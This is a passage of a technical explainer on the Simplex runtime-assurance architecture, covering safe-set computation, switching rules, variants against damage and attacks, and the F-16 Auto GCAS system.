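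The assumption of a perfect test matters even more for Simplex, where the decision module performs the test. If the test misses a tenth of the complex program's failures, the chance of failure with a simple backup and the smaller budget rises from 0.36% to about 2.1%. Most of that risk comes from the missed failures. The calculation also leaves out the effort to build and verify the test.

The assumption of a fixed budget may have held up worst, now that language models have made programs cheaper to write, as The Shape of Code reports. But cheaper code doesn't necessarily make the last few bugs cheap to find, and finding them is the expensive part according to Sha's second postulate.

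Sha applied the same division to the whole computer system. In Foo's summary, the high-assurance side has a classical controller designed to keep the plant stable from as many states as possible, a minimal operating system, and well-established redundant hardware. The high-performance side can use commercial operating systems, standard hardware, and control methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. Simplex therefore explicitly had a place for a learned controller by 2001, although nothing in the design was specific to learning.

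### From sorting to steering

Sha's sorting example, in which a slow, verified program guards a fast, unverified one, was simpler in 2001 than in the later version described above.

As Foo presents it, the system passes the output of quicksort, the fast program, through bubble sort, the verified slow one. Bubble sort compares neighbouring items and swaps any that are in the wrong order, repeating until no swaps are needed. For a list of 1,000 items, it needs only one pass of 999 comparisons to confirm that quicksort sorted the list correctly, and about half a million comparisons to sort the list if it is still completely reversed. The result is correct in both cases. However, bubble sort can't restore an item that quicksort has lost, and it never starts if quicksort never finishes. The protected list and the timer in Sha's 2008 version handle these two failures.

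Bubble sort can recover from any arrangement of the items, so it can take over at any point, however badly quicksort has scrambled the list. But a physical plant can reach states from which no controller can recover it, so the decision module cannot wait for a bad result before intervening.

Sha's solution is a kind of *forward recovery*, in which a system continues from its current state instead of restoring an earlier one. Feedback controllers do this constantly by measuring the difference between the plant's actual state and its target, then issuing commands that reduce it. A bad command from the advanced controller increases this difference, but the fallback controller can correct it if it has not grown too large. Foo gives Ethernet as another example, since a computer network can correct occasional collisions between messages more easily than it can prevent them all.

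A Simplex system must take control away from a faulty advanced controller while the plant is still in the safe set, which Sha called the *recovery region*. In Foo's account, Sha required the fallback controller both to keep the plant within its constraints and to bring it to its target from that region. The decision module has to switch controllers at the edge of the recovery region, so engineers need to calculate that edge before running the advanced controller.

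## How does the decision module know when to switch?

Engineers work out the edge of the safe set from a model of the plant and the fallback controller. They can do this in advance and give the decision module a formula to check, or have the module predict a recovery at every control step. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, based their switching rules on the paths a plant follows through its *state space*, the set of all possible states, with one dimension for each number in the state. The state space of a pendulum on a cart has four dimensions: the cart's position and speed, and the rod's angle and rate of rotation.

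### Fitting an ellipsoid

The stopping-distance formula gives the car's safe set exactly, but most plants have no such formula. The Simplex designers used a more general method that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It finds a region that the plant provably cannot leave under the fallback controller, although this region may be much smaller than the true safe set.

Engineers first *linearise* the plant, which means replacing its equations of motion with simpler ones in which every effect is proportional to its cause. For example, gravity tips a pendulum over with a force that depends on the sine of the rod's angle, and the linear version uses the angle itself. At 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) this is wrong by less than 1%, but at 1 radian (57 degrees) it is wrong by 19%. The simplified equations have the form

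*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*.

Here *x* is the state, measured relative to the target, *ẋ* is the state's rate of change and *u* is the command. *A* and *B* are matrices (tables of numbers) that describe the plant. The fallback controller sets *u* = *Kx*, where the matrix *K* determines how strongly it reacts to each part of the state.

A *Lyapunov function* *V* assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls while the fallback controller runs. So if *V* is below 1 when that controller takes over, it stays below 1. For a linear plant, engineers can use *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, which adds up squares and products of the state's variables, weighted by the matrix *P*. The states with *V* below 1 then form an *ellipsoid*, which is an ellipse in two dimensions and a stretched ball in three. If no state in the ellipsoid breaks a safety rule, it is a safe set.

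Hobbs and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. A plant has position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback controller commands an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂, so it acts like a spring with a damper. They use the function

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

Under this fallback, *V* changes at a rate of −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The ellipse *V* < 1 extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it.

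A computer can find *K* and *P* together. Engineers express the requirements as *linear matrix inequalities*. Each one requires a matrix to be positive definite or negative definite, which is roughly the matrix version of a number being positive or negative, and the entries of that matrix must depend linearly on the unknowns. The requirement that *V* falls isn't linear at first, because it multiplies *P* by *K*. Substituting *Q* = *P*⁻¹ and *Y* = *KQ* turns it into

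*AQ* + *QA*ᵀ + *BY* + *Y*ᵀ*B*ᵀ < 0,

where no unknown multiplies another. Further inequalities keep the ellipsoid within the safety rules and the command within the motor's limits. The solver then looks for the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them all.

In the slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) trace this method to Danbing Seto and Lui Sha's 1999 report on the inverted pendulum. Seto, Ferreira and Marz used it a year later to design a fallback controller for landing an F-16 automatically. The method needs very little computation during operation. For the pendulum, the decision module can calculate *V* with about twenty multiplications.

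### Why the ellipsoid is cautious

The ellipsoid leaves out many states from which the fallback controller could recover. In the spring example, a plant at rest at position 0.95 has *V* of about 1.08, so it is outside the ellipse. But the fallback would bring it inside within 0.4 time units without breaking a rule.

According to Bak and colleagues, states are lost partly because the method only allows those from which the fallback never commands more than the motor can deliver. A motor running at its limit may still be able to keep the plant safe. In the spring example, the fallback commands accelerations of up to 1.27 within the ellipse. If the largest possible acceleration were 1, engineers would have to shrink the ellipse to about 62% of its area.

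An ellipsoid can also leave out many safe states, especially when the plant has many variables. Bak and colleagues compare a ball with the box that just encloses it. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten. If the true safe set is shaped more like a box, an ellipsoid has to miss most of it when there are many dimensions.

Engineers also need a buffer inside the ellipsoid's edge, because the plant keeps moving between checks. Bak and colleagues explain that the offline method has to consider how far the plant could travel in one control period under any command the advanced controller might send. The module must switch before the plant comes within that distance of the edge, even if the command it has just received is harmless.

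These losses make the system less useful but no less safe. Linearisation, however, can make the calculation wrong. A proof about the linear equations covers the real plant only if engineers account for how the plant differs from those equations.

The boundary can have a shape other than an ellipsoid. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a provably correct Simplex design based on *barrier certificates*, which are functions whose sign separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. Safety filters for learning agents often use related functions.

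### Mapping the safe set in advance

Another approach is to divide the state space into a grid, simulate the fallback controller from each grid point and record which points it can recover from. The recoverable region can have any shape, and the simulation can include a motor running at its limit.

There are too many points to simulate. Bak and colleagues consider a plant with 11 dimensions and 100 divisions in each, which gives 10²² points. At a millionth of a second per simulation, simulating them all would take 317 million years. In a year, a computer could manage only about 17 divisions per dimension, which means testing an angle about every 20 degrees. The decision module would also need to store the map. Even with a fine grid, the simulations would not prove anything about the states between its points.

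*Reachability analysis* closes these gaps by calculating with whole sets of states. A *reachable set* contains every state the plant could occupy within a given time, allowing for disturbances. In their survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan explain that the problem can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case. Practical tools therefore compute a larger set that contains the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one.

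*Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) proposes a *sandbox* to confine a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. To build one by reachability analysis, engineers make two calculations.

1. They find the states from which the plant could break a safety rule while the fallback controller is in charge. These states are unrecoverable.
2. They find the states from which the plant could become unrecoverable within one control period, whatever the advanced controller commands. The decision module has to switch if the plant enters any of these.

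The resulting sets can have complicated shapes that are hard to compute accurately or store on a small computer. Bak and colleagues report that one reachability tool produced 3 megabytes of output for just ten time steps of a nine-dimensional biological model.

### Predicting a recovery

The decision module can avoid storing a large map by testing only the states it needs. At each step, it predicts where the advanced command would take the plant and then simulates the fallback controller from there. Hobbs and colleagues call a safe set *explicit* if engineers describe it in advance and *implicit* if the module tests it by prediction.

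A simulation cannot run forever, so it needs a place to stop. Engineers choose a small *backup set*, which is a set of states already known to be safe under the fallback controller. A state passes if

- the simulated plant breaks no safety rule between now and time *T*, and
- the plant is in the backup set at time *T*.

The first condition covers the recovery, and the second covers everything after it. A backup set is often easy to find from knowledge of the machine. A car can stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can coast in an orbit that avoids other spacecraft. However, the slightest disturbance pushes the plant out of a single state or orbit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback that draws the plant back, or a larger safe region around that state or orbit.

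In one simulation, a spacecraft has to stay at least half a kilometre from another. Every second, an optimisation program searches for a manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft from its predicted state to a safe coasting path. If the program finds one, the advanced controller's command goes through.

The two approaches can be combined. A larger backup set takes more effort to prepare, but the module then needs only a short simulation to check that the plant reaches it. An explicit safe set is the extreme case, where the plant must already be in the backup set and no simulation is needed.

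Prediction works better for plants with many dimensions and for changing conditions, because engineers can update the simulation without recalculating a whole region. But errors can build up during a long prediction. A computer also checks a simulated path only at discrete times, so it can miss a brief violation between checks. Engineers can use smaller time steps or leave a margin that covers the gaps.

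### Reachability in real time

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combines the ellipsoid with prediction. The decision module may let the plant leave the ellipsoid if it can show that the fallback controller will bring it back without breaking a rule. The ellipsoid becomes the backup set, so the calculation only has to cover the plant's short return to it.

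Their slides explain how the module computes a reachable set quickly. The algorithm starts with a box around the plant's possible states. Engineers supply a function that gives limits on how fast each variable can change anywhere in a given box. From these limits, the algorithm calculates how far each face of the box could move in a short time. It then checks the limits again in the space the face would cross, in case the plant can move faster there, and enlarges that space if necessary. After moving the faces, it repeats the process from the new box.

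When the algorithm has covered the whole recovery, it halves the time step and starts again, repeating until its time runs out. Each pass gives a more precise answer. Boxes fit most reachable sets poorly, and the errors accumulate, so this method would work badly for long predictions.

Bak and colleagues tested the design on a four-dimensional inverted pendulum whose motor had limited force. They report that the usable region was 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone. Literally, that means 3.27 times as large, but the journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the region as "over twice as large", which suggests a factor of 2.27. The slides give 247% as the best possible improvement, judged by simulation. On either reading, the method captured more than 90% of the states that were recoverable in simulation. This is impressive for one small plant,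 but it doesn't show how well boxes would work in ten dimensions.

The calculation also has to finish on time. The researchers ran the 2016 version on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, and describe this as the first real-time demonstration of its kind on embedded hardware. The algorithm gets more precise the longer it runs, but many safety-critical systems need a guaranteed limit on how long each task can take. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) adapts an existing algorithm to provide one. The smallest limit it guarantees on an Infineon XMC4500 chip is 32.861 milliseconds. That would fit within the 100 milliseconds available to a system that checks ten times a second. A system that checks fifty times a second has only 20 milliseconds per step, so it would need a faster chip or a simpler test.

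### Ten checks a second

Even with a perfect description of the safe set, the decision module can switch too late if it tests the wrong moment. Hobbs and colleagues test a car whose advanced controller always demands full acceleration, starting it from rest at a distance of 1.75 from the wall. The module checks ten times a second, and one time unit is one second. The table shows the three checks that matter. The safety margin is 2*d* − *v*², as before, and the car can stop in time only if the margin is zero or more.

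| Time | Distance | Speed | Margin now | Margin after another step of full acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.03 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 s | 0.905 | 1.3 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 1.4 s | 0.77 | 1.4 | −0.42 | −1.00 |

A module that tests the *next* state brakes at 1.3 seconds, because another step of acceleration would make the margin negative. The car needs 0.845 units to stop and has 0.905, so it stops 0.06 short of the wall.

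A module that tests only the *present* state finds a positive margin at 1.3 seconds and lets the car accelerate. It brakes at 1.4 seconds, when the car needs 0.98 units to stop and has only 0.77. The car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.65. The formula, the fallback and the model of the car are all correct, and the car crashes only because the module tests a tenth of a second too late.

A module that tests the present state can still be safe if it has a large enough buffer. One step of full acceleration reduces the margin by 0.4*v* + 0.02, so the module should brake whenever the margin is smaller than that. In this run it would also brake at 1.3 seconds. But it has to assume that the next command will be full acceleration. In the earlier example of a car at distance 2 with speed 1.9, the margin was 0.39, and a module that tested the next state could let the car coast for one more step.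 The buffer at that speed is 0.78, so a module that tested the present state would already be braking.

For a continuously monitored plant, Hobbs and colleagues write this kind of buffer as a small positive number ε. The fallback should take over when the safety margin is at or below ε. Their printed formula reverses the inequality, which contradicts their explanation and would put the fallback in control deep inside the safe set.

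A module that predicts recoveries can use "standing still or moving away from the wall" as its backup set. At 1.2 seconds, it simulates one step of acceleration followed by 1.3 seconds of braking, and the simulated car stops in time. At 1.3 seconds, the simulated car hits the wall, so the module brakes at the same moment as a module that uses the formula. If the braking simulation can cover only one second, the module rejects any command that would take the speed above 1, because the simulated car would still be moving at the end. It then brakes at 1.0 seconds and stops the car 0.75 short of the wall.

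Reachable sets let the module allow for uncertainty about the brakes. Suppose the brakes' maximum strength could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. At 1.2 seconds, the module predicts that if the car accelerates for another step and then brakes, it will stop somewhere between 0.06 in front of the wall and 0.15 beyond it. Some of these outcomes are crashes, so the module brakes immediately. Even with the weakest brakes, the car then stops 0.13 short of the wall.

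### Giving control back

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. In an *unlatched* system, the advanced controller regains control as soon as its command passes the test again. In a *latched* system, the fallback controller stays in charge until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues' examples include a fixed time, a particular state of the plant or a decision by a human operator. Unlike an unlatched module, which needs only the current state and command, a latched module must also store which controller is in charge.

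The car stops 0.06 short of the wall only if the module is latched. With an unlatched module, the car brakes from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds, slowing to 0.2. The margin is still 0.12, and at that speed one step of full acceleration uses up only 0.10, so the module passes the advanced command. It rejects the next one, brakes again, and stops the car at 2.8 seconds, 0.01 from the wall.

This rapid switching is called *chatter*. It doesn't break the safety guarantee in the model, because the module checks every step separately. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out motors and valves, interrupt other equipment and give passengers an unpleasant ride. It can also leave the plant very close to the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model matters more.

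One remedy is *hysteresis*, using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. In the spring example, the fallback could take over when *V* reaches 0.9 and hand back control when *V* has fallen to 0.5, which gives the advanced controller some room before it triggers another switch. A Lyapunov function guarantees that *V* will fall, but engineers must calculate separately how long this will take. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing designs for fallback controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting the plant's course, and they add one.

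Hysteresis based on the safety margin would not work for the car. Full braking keeps the margin constant while the car is moving towards the wall, so the margin would never reach a stricter threshold for release. The release condition has to depend on something else, such as whether the advanced controller chooses a route away from the wall.

Engineers can also blend the two commands, giving the fallback more influence as the plant approaches the edge of the safe region. This makes the switch less abrupt, but the blended command is new, so the module has to check it too.

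## What must be trusted for the guarantee to hold?

A switching rule is useful only if the decision module is running and the plant still behaves like the model. Simplex proofs usually assume both. They also tend to assume that nobody is attacking the system and that there is only one controller to guard. Researchers have built a variant of Simplex to relax each of these assumptions:

- **The computer works.** System-Level Simplex runs the fallback controller and decision module on separate hardware.
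- **The plant has not changed.** L1Simplex and RSimplex allow for physical damage.
- **Nobody is attacking.** The Secure System Simplex Architecture times the advanced controller to detect malicious code.
- **There is only one controller.** Component-based Simplex coordinates several controllers, each with its own fallback.

The earlier Simplex and runtime assurance designs all rely on a verified fallback controller, which some later designs do without. Most of the earlier designs also rely on accurate sensors and correctly written safety rules.

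### Moving the trusted parts to another chip

Early Simplex systems ran all three parts as application software. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety* that even formally verified software of this kind depends on the operating system and the processor.

One solution is to move the fallback controller and decision module to a separate device. *S3A*, which builds on this design, uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. In its pendulum prototype, the sensors and motor connect to the FPGA, and an ordinary computer runs the advanced controller. The computer reads the sensor data from the FPGA and sends back a command. The FPGA computes a fallback command from the same data and chooses which of the two commands to send to the motor. If the computer crashes, the FPGA can keep balancing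 the pendulum.

Bak and colleagues tested System-Level Simplex on a pendulum by deliberately introducing faults, and report that the design coped with faults in both the control software and the operating system. The fallback no longer needs the computer, which is a better reason to trust the design than these tests, since they cover only the faults that someone thought to introduce.

They also applied the design to a pacemaker, which has to keep working after a fault because switching it off could kill the patient. They compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker. The comparison did not cover patient outcomes.

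### When the plant is damaged

Damage can make a safe set wrong. If a wheel on a pendulum's cart is damaged, for example, extra friction changes how the cart responds to the motor, and the fallback controller may no longer be able to recover from every state in the ellipsoid computed before the damage.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, add a term to the linear model of the plant:

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*(*x*, *t*).

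The unknown function *f* covers everything the original model leaves out, including the effects of damage. It is small for a healthy plant but may become large after damage.

The *uncertainty monitor* estimates *f* by comparing the plant's motion with the motion the model predicts for the same command. It smooths the result with a *low-pass filter*, which keeps slow changes and removes most of the fast ones. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the command was sensible, so a bug in the advanced controller does not look like damage. RSimplex switches to the fallback controller if the estimate is larger than a healthy plant could produce, or if the plant is about to leave the safe set.

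Suppose the ground under the car from the earlier sections starts to slope towards the wall, adding 0.2 to its acceleration. The model predicts that a coasting car will hold its speed, so the monitor can detect the slope as soon as the car speeds up. But full braking now slows the car at a rate of only 0.8, so the highest speed from which it can stop at distance 2 falls from 2 to about 1.79. A car already going faster than that will hit the wall even if the monitor detects the slope, so engineers have to shrink the safe set in advance to allow for the worst change they expect.

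RSimplex does this with a robust fallback controller, which subtracts an estimate of the disturbance from its normal command. This cancels much of the slow part of the disturbance. The rest can push the plant off its ideal path by at most a distance ε, which engineers can calculate. They shrink the ellipsoid by ε, so that a plant inside the smaller region when control switches stays inside the original one.

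Wang and colleagues offer two versions of this controller. One uses the uncertainty monitor's estimate directly. The other, an *L1 adaptive controller*, makes its own estimate by predicting the plant's state and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. L1Simplex, a preliminary version of RSimplex from 2013, also used an L1 adaptive controller, and RSimplex extends the method to nonlinear faults.

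The tests of RSimplex were simulations, mainly of a simplified model of an aircraft's pitching motion. In 5,000 runs with damage at different times, the monitor detected 99.9% of cases within 0.2 seconds. It missed a disturbance that tripled in strength but oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter removed most of it. The rule based on the safe set would still trigger a switch if the plant drifted to the edge of that set, but recovery would take longer.

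The proof holds only if engineers know an upper limit on the damage, failures are separated by a minimum time, and the sensors and actuators keep working. The last condition excludes a jammed elevator and the wet road in the first section, which weakened the car's brakes. A monitor would have difficulty detecting the weaker brakes anyway, since they don't affect how the car moves until it brakes.

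### When someone attacks the controller

*S3A* was a response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. The worm made motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz alternate between much higher frequencies and 2 hertz, which could damage them.

Separate hardware limits an attacker, because taking over the main computer does not give them control of the fallback. S3A adds a way to notice the attack sooner, by monitoring how long control programs take to run. These programs usually do the same work in every cycle, so their running time barely varies, and malicious code running alongside them changes it.

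In the prototype, the main computer sends the FPGA a message when the control task starts and another when it ends. It also sends messages while idle, so that an attacker cannot use the spare time unnoticed. The FPGA checks the timing of these messages. If the control task takes less than 4.6 microseconds or more than 5.7, the system switches to the fallback controller.

S3A can detect a timing change of about 0.6 microseconds and reacts within 5.7 microseconds. (The measurements show that 0.6 microseconds is the size of the change, although the paper's abstract gives it as the detection time.) The researchers also sent the motor its maximum voltage to knock the pendulum over. Simplex without the timing check took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect this, but still kept the pendulum safe.

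These results come from favourable conditions. The "malicious code" was a loop of extra arithmetic, and the researchers disabled interrupts and kept other programs off the processor core to steady the timing. Even then, traffic between the computer and the FPGA occasionally greatly slowed the control task. A less predictable computer would need wider timing limits, which would make an attack easier to miss.

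S3A can also miss attacks that don't change how long the program takes to run, such as one that changes a single number in the control law. The decision module would then have to detect the attack from its effect on the plant, and it checks only the safety rules it has. If it had no rule about motor frequency, it would let through the kind of commands that Stuxnet sent.

### When several controllers depend on each other

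Large machines often have one controller that chooses a destination, another that steers and a third that drives the motors. One controller's fallback may be safe only if the others behave in a certain way, so giving each its own fallback is not enough to guarantee safety.

In 2007, Crenshaw and colleagues introduced a Simplex reference model meant to limit how far faults in unreliable components spread. In her dissertation, Crenshaw applied Simplex to a fleet of model cars that sometimes collided. Her version of the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain.

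*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses *assume-guarantee contracts* between components. Each contract lists what a component assumes about the rest of the system and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

The example is a rover without a map that visits a series of targets and recharges at power stations along the way. A mission planner chooses where to go next, and a navigation component steers. The planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it passed, and navigation's fallback gets it there by retracing its path. The planner's contract is roughly as follows.

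- **Assumption:** once the rover turns back, the return trip uses at most (1 + ε) times the energy it has used since passing the power station.
- **Guarantee:** the battery always holds more energy than the rover needs to get back.

The planner makes a decision at regular intervals, so it has to allow for the rover travelling further before the next one. It switches to its fallback when

*B* ≤ *E*step + *E*back + *E*turn + (1 + ε)*F*.

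*B* is the energy left in the battery and *F* is the energy used since the last power station. *E*step is the most energy the rover could use before the next decision, *E*back is the energy needed to retrace that extra distance, and *E*turn is the energy needed to turn around.

In the simulation, a full battery holds 100 units, *E*step and *E*back are each 2.032, *E*turn is 1.524 and ε is zero. If the rover has used 20 units since the last power station, it has to turn back once the battery is down to about 25.6 units. In the run that Phan and colleagues describe, it turned back with 29.07 units and arrived with 0.07. They take this as a sign that the rule wastes little energy. The rule also leaves almost no room for error, because the rover would have run out of power if the return trip had used 1% more energy than the outward one.

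The planner's rule depends only on the energy limit in the contract, not on how navigation works. Navigation guarantees that limit only when its fallback, rather than its advanced controller, is in control. So when the planner switches to its fallback, navigation has to switch to its own. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching* and implement it with a direct signal between the two decision modules.

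The proof then combines the contracts. If navigation guarantees the energy limit, and the planner keeps enough power in the battery whenever that limit holds, the rover won't run out of power. Without contracts, engineers might have to analyse every combination of advanced and fallback controllers, and a system with ten Simplex pairs has 1,024 combinations.

The chain of contracts has to end in assumptions. Navigation's guarantees depend on physical ones, including that the rover can stop instantly. The contract for the motors and the rover itself lists these as guarantees, but Phan and colleagues assume them without proof.

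### Who checks the checker?

Hobbs and colleagues ask what must be trusted in any runtime assurance system. A second system could check the first, but then a third would be needed to check the second. The chain has to end with something simple enough to verify directly.

Supporters of Simplex therefore favour simple switching logic, such as the ellipsoid test. Real-time reachability lets the advanced controller stay in control in more states, but engineers then have to verify a much more complicated algorithm. Designers may therefore have to trust more code if they want fewer unnecessary interventions.

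Supporters also favour recovery manoeuvres planned in advance. Engineers can verify these before the system operates, the computer has less to calculate, and human operators can learn what to expect. The F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, for example, has a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up. But a fixed manoeuvre may not be the best one for the situation, so the system may have to intervene earlier.

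Engineers have also applied formal verification to the checker. One method is *model checking*, in which a computer explores every state a model of the system can reach. Crenshaw used it on her Simplex models, one of which represents the decision module as a machine with five states. Hobbs and colleagues cite formal verification of a Simplex system for controlling a spacecraft's orientation and of switching logic for automatic manoeuvres. They distinguish verifying an algorithm from verifying the software that implements it. A proof that the switching rule is correct does not rule out coding mistakes in the program that applies it.

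Some variants add parts that must be trusted. RSimplex needs a verified uncertainty monitor, S3A needs a timing monitor, and the rover needs contracts and a signal between its decision modules. *S3A* anticipates the objection that it has "just moved the problem" to the FPGA. It answers that the FPGA only has to keep the plant safe, so upgrades go into the advanced controller without changing the safety logic. System-Level Simplex has a stronger answer, because it removes an operating system from the parts that the guarantee depends on.

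How much an added part matters depends on what it can do when it fails. If S3A's timing monitor fails, it may interrupt the advanced controller needlessly or miss an attack, but the decision module still checks the plant. The same is true of RSimplex's uncertainty monitor if it only triggers a switch. But in one version of RSimplex, the fallback controller also uses the monitor's estimate to calculate its commands, so a faulty estimate could make the fallback unsafe. Similarly, if the signal between the rover's decision modules fails, the rover may head for a power station under a navigation controller that does not limit the trip's energy use.

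## How did the Air Force and NASA use runtime assurance in flight?

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014 to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. The pilot acts as the advanced controller and, like the patient with the morphine button in Sha's example, cannot be verified.

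Auto GCAS is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Such collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

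Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why this was not enough: warning systems are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a conscious pilot may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, date the start of research on Auto GCAS to the mid-1980s, about ten years before the 1995 Simplex report. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who managed some of the system's flight tests, starts his timeline of the research with an automated system for flying attack manoeuvres and does not mention Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex system with an implicit safe set, but that classification describes how it works, not where the idea came from.

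### Predicting the last moment to pull up

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes the mechanism, which runs continuously during flight.

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction covers the delay before the aircraft responds, the recovery manoeuvre and the climb that follows. It allows for the aircraft's mass, the load it carries and its available thrust.
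2. The computer scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead. It divides the scanned area into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band, which gives a simple side view of the ground.
3. It compares the predicted path with this side view, adding a buffer for errors.
4. If the two meet, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. The autopilot returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

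This method predicts a recovery as Simplex does, with the roll and pull-up as the fallback controller. It needs no new sensors. Keeping only the highest point in each band makes the comparison fast, but a hill beside the flight path may then be treated as if it were in the path and trigger a recovery too early.

The height needed for a recovery depends heavily on the dive. If the wings are already level and the speed stays constant, the aircraft loses a height of

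(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(5 − cos γ)/4]

during a 5g pull-up. Here *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the angle of the dive and ln is the natural logarithm. At 400 knots, this comes to about 1,000 feet for a 45-degree dive but only about 54 feet for a 10-degree dive.

### Do no harm

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the detailed rules that follow from these requirements.

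| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting system has failed; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
| Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; the pilot can turn the system off or choose a lower level of protection |
| Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer; stop as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground |

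The first priority guards against failures in the safety system itself. For example, if the navigation system wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, an automatic recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs its own hardware and software checks and does not start a recovery if they find a fault.

Auto GCAS reverses the default in Simplex. Sha's decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that Auto GCAS instead leaves the pilot in control if it can't establish that there is a danger or that a recovery would help. It therefore doesn't offer the Simplex guarantee. An aircraft can fly into the ground on a landing approach, or with a failed navigation sensor, even when Auto GCAS meets all its requirements.

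The reversal makes sense for a trained pilot, who is usually right, because most interventions in uncertain cases would probably be mistakes. The reversal is harder to justify for an agent early in training, which is often wrong.

### How early is too early?

Preventing collisions ranks below avoiding interference because a system can't prevent collisions once pilots turn it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified false warnings as the main limitation of the ground-avoidance technology of the time. Pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. During later research on Auto GCAS, one pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

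The developers needed to know how late a recovery must start so that pilots would not resent it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached their comfort limit. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety ratings helped show whether a pilot had started the recovery sooner or later than intended.

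The researchers measured the results as *time available*, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before even the best recovery would scrape the ground. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground instead. The researchers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the *nuisance budget*.

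The formula above shows why time works better. The table gives approximate heights for an aircraft flying at 400 knots with its wings already level.

| Dive angle | Lowest height for a successful 5g recovery | Height with 1.5 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 54 ft | 230 ft |
| 45° | 1,000 ft | 1,720 ft |
| 90° | 3,160 ft | 4,170 ft |

In each case, the system has to start the recovery between the two heights. If it always started at 500 feet, it would annoy pilots in the shallow dive and be too late in the other two.

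The interval also has to cover the system's errors. If the combined errors of the map, the navigation system and the autopilot could amount to two seconds of flight, no setting would avoid both nuisance recoveries and crashes. One of the main objectives of the flight tests that Skoog managed was to measure each source of error. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which reduces nuisance recoveries but gives less protection.

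Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, in California, about why they trusted the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the familiar recovery manoeuvre and a pair of arrows on the display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. The study is useful but limited evidence, because test pilots may not be typical and Skoog co-wrote it.

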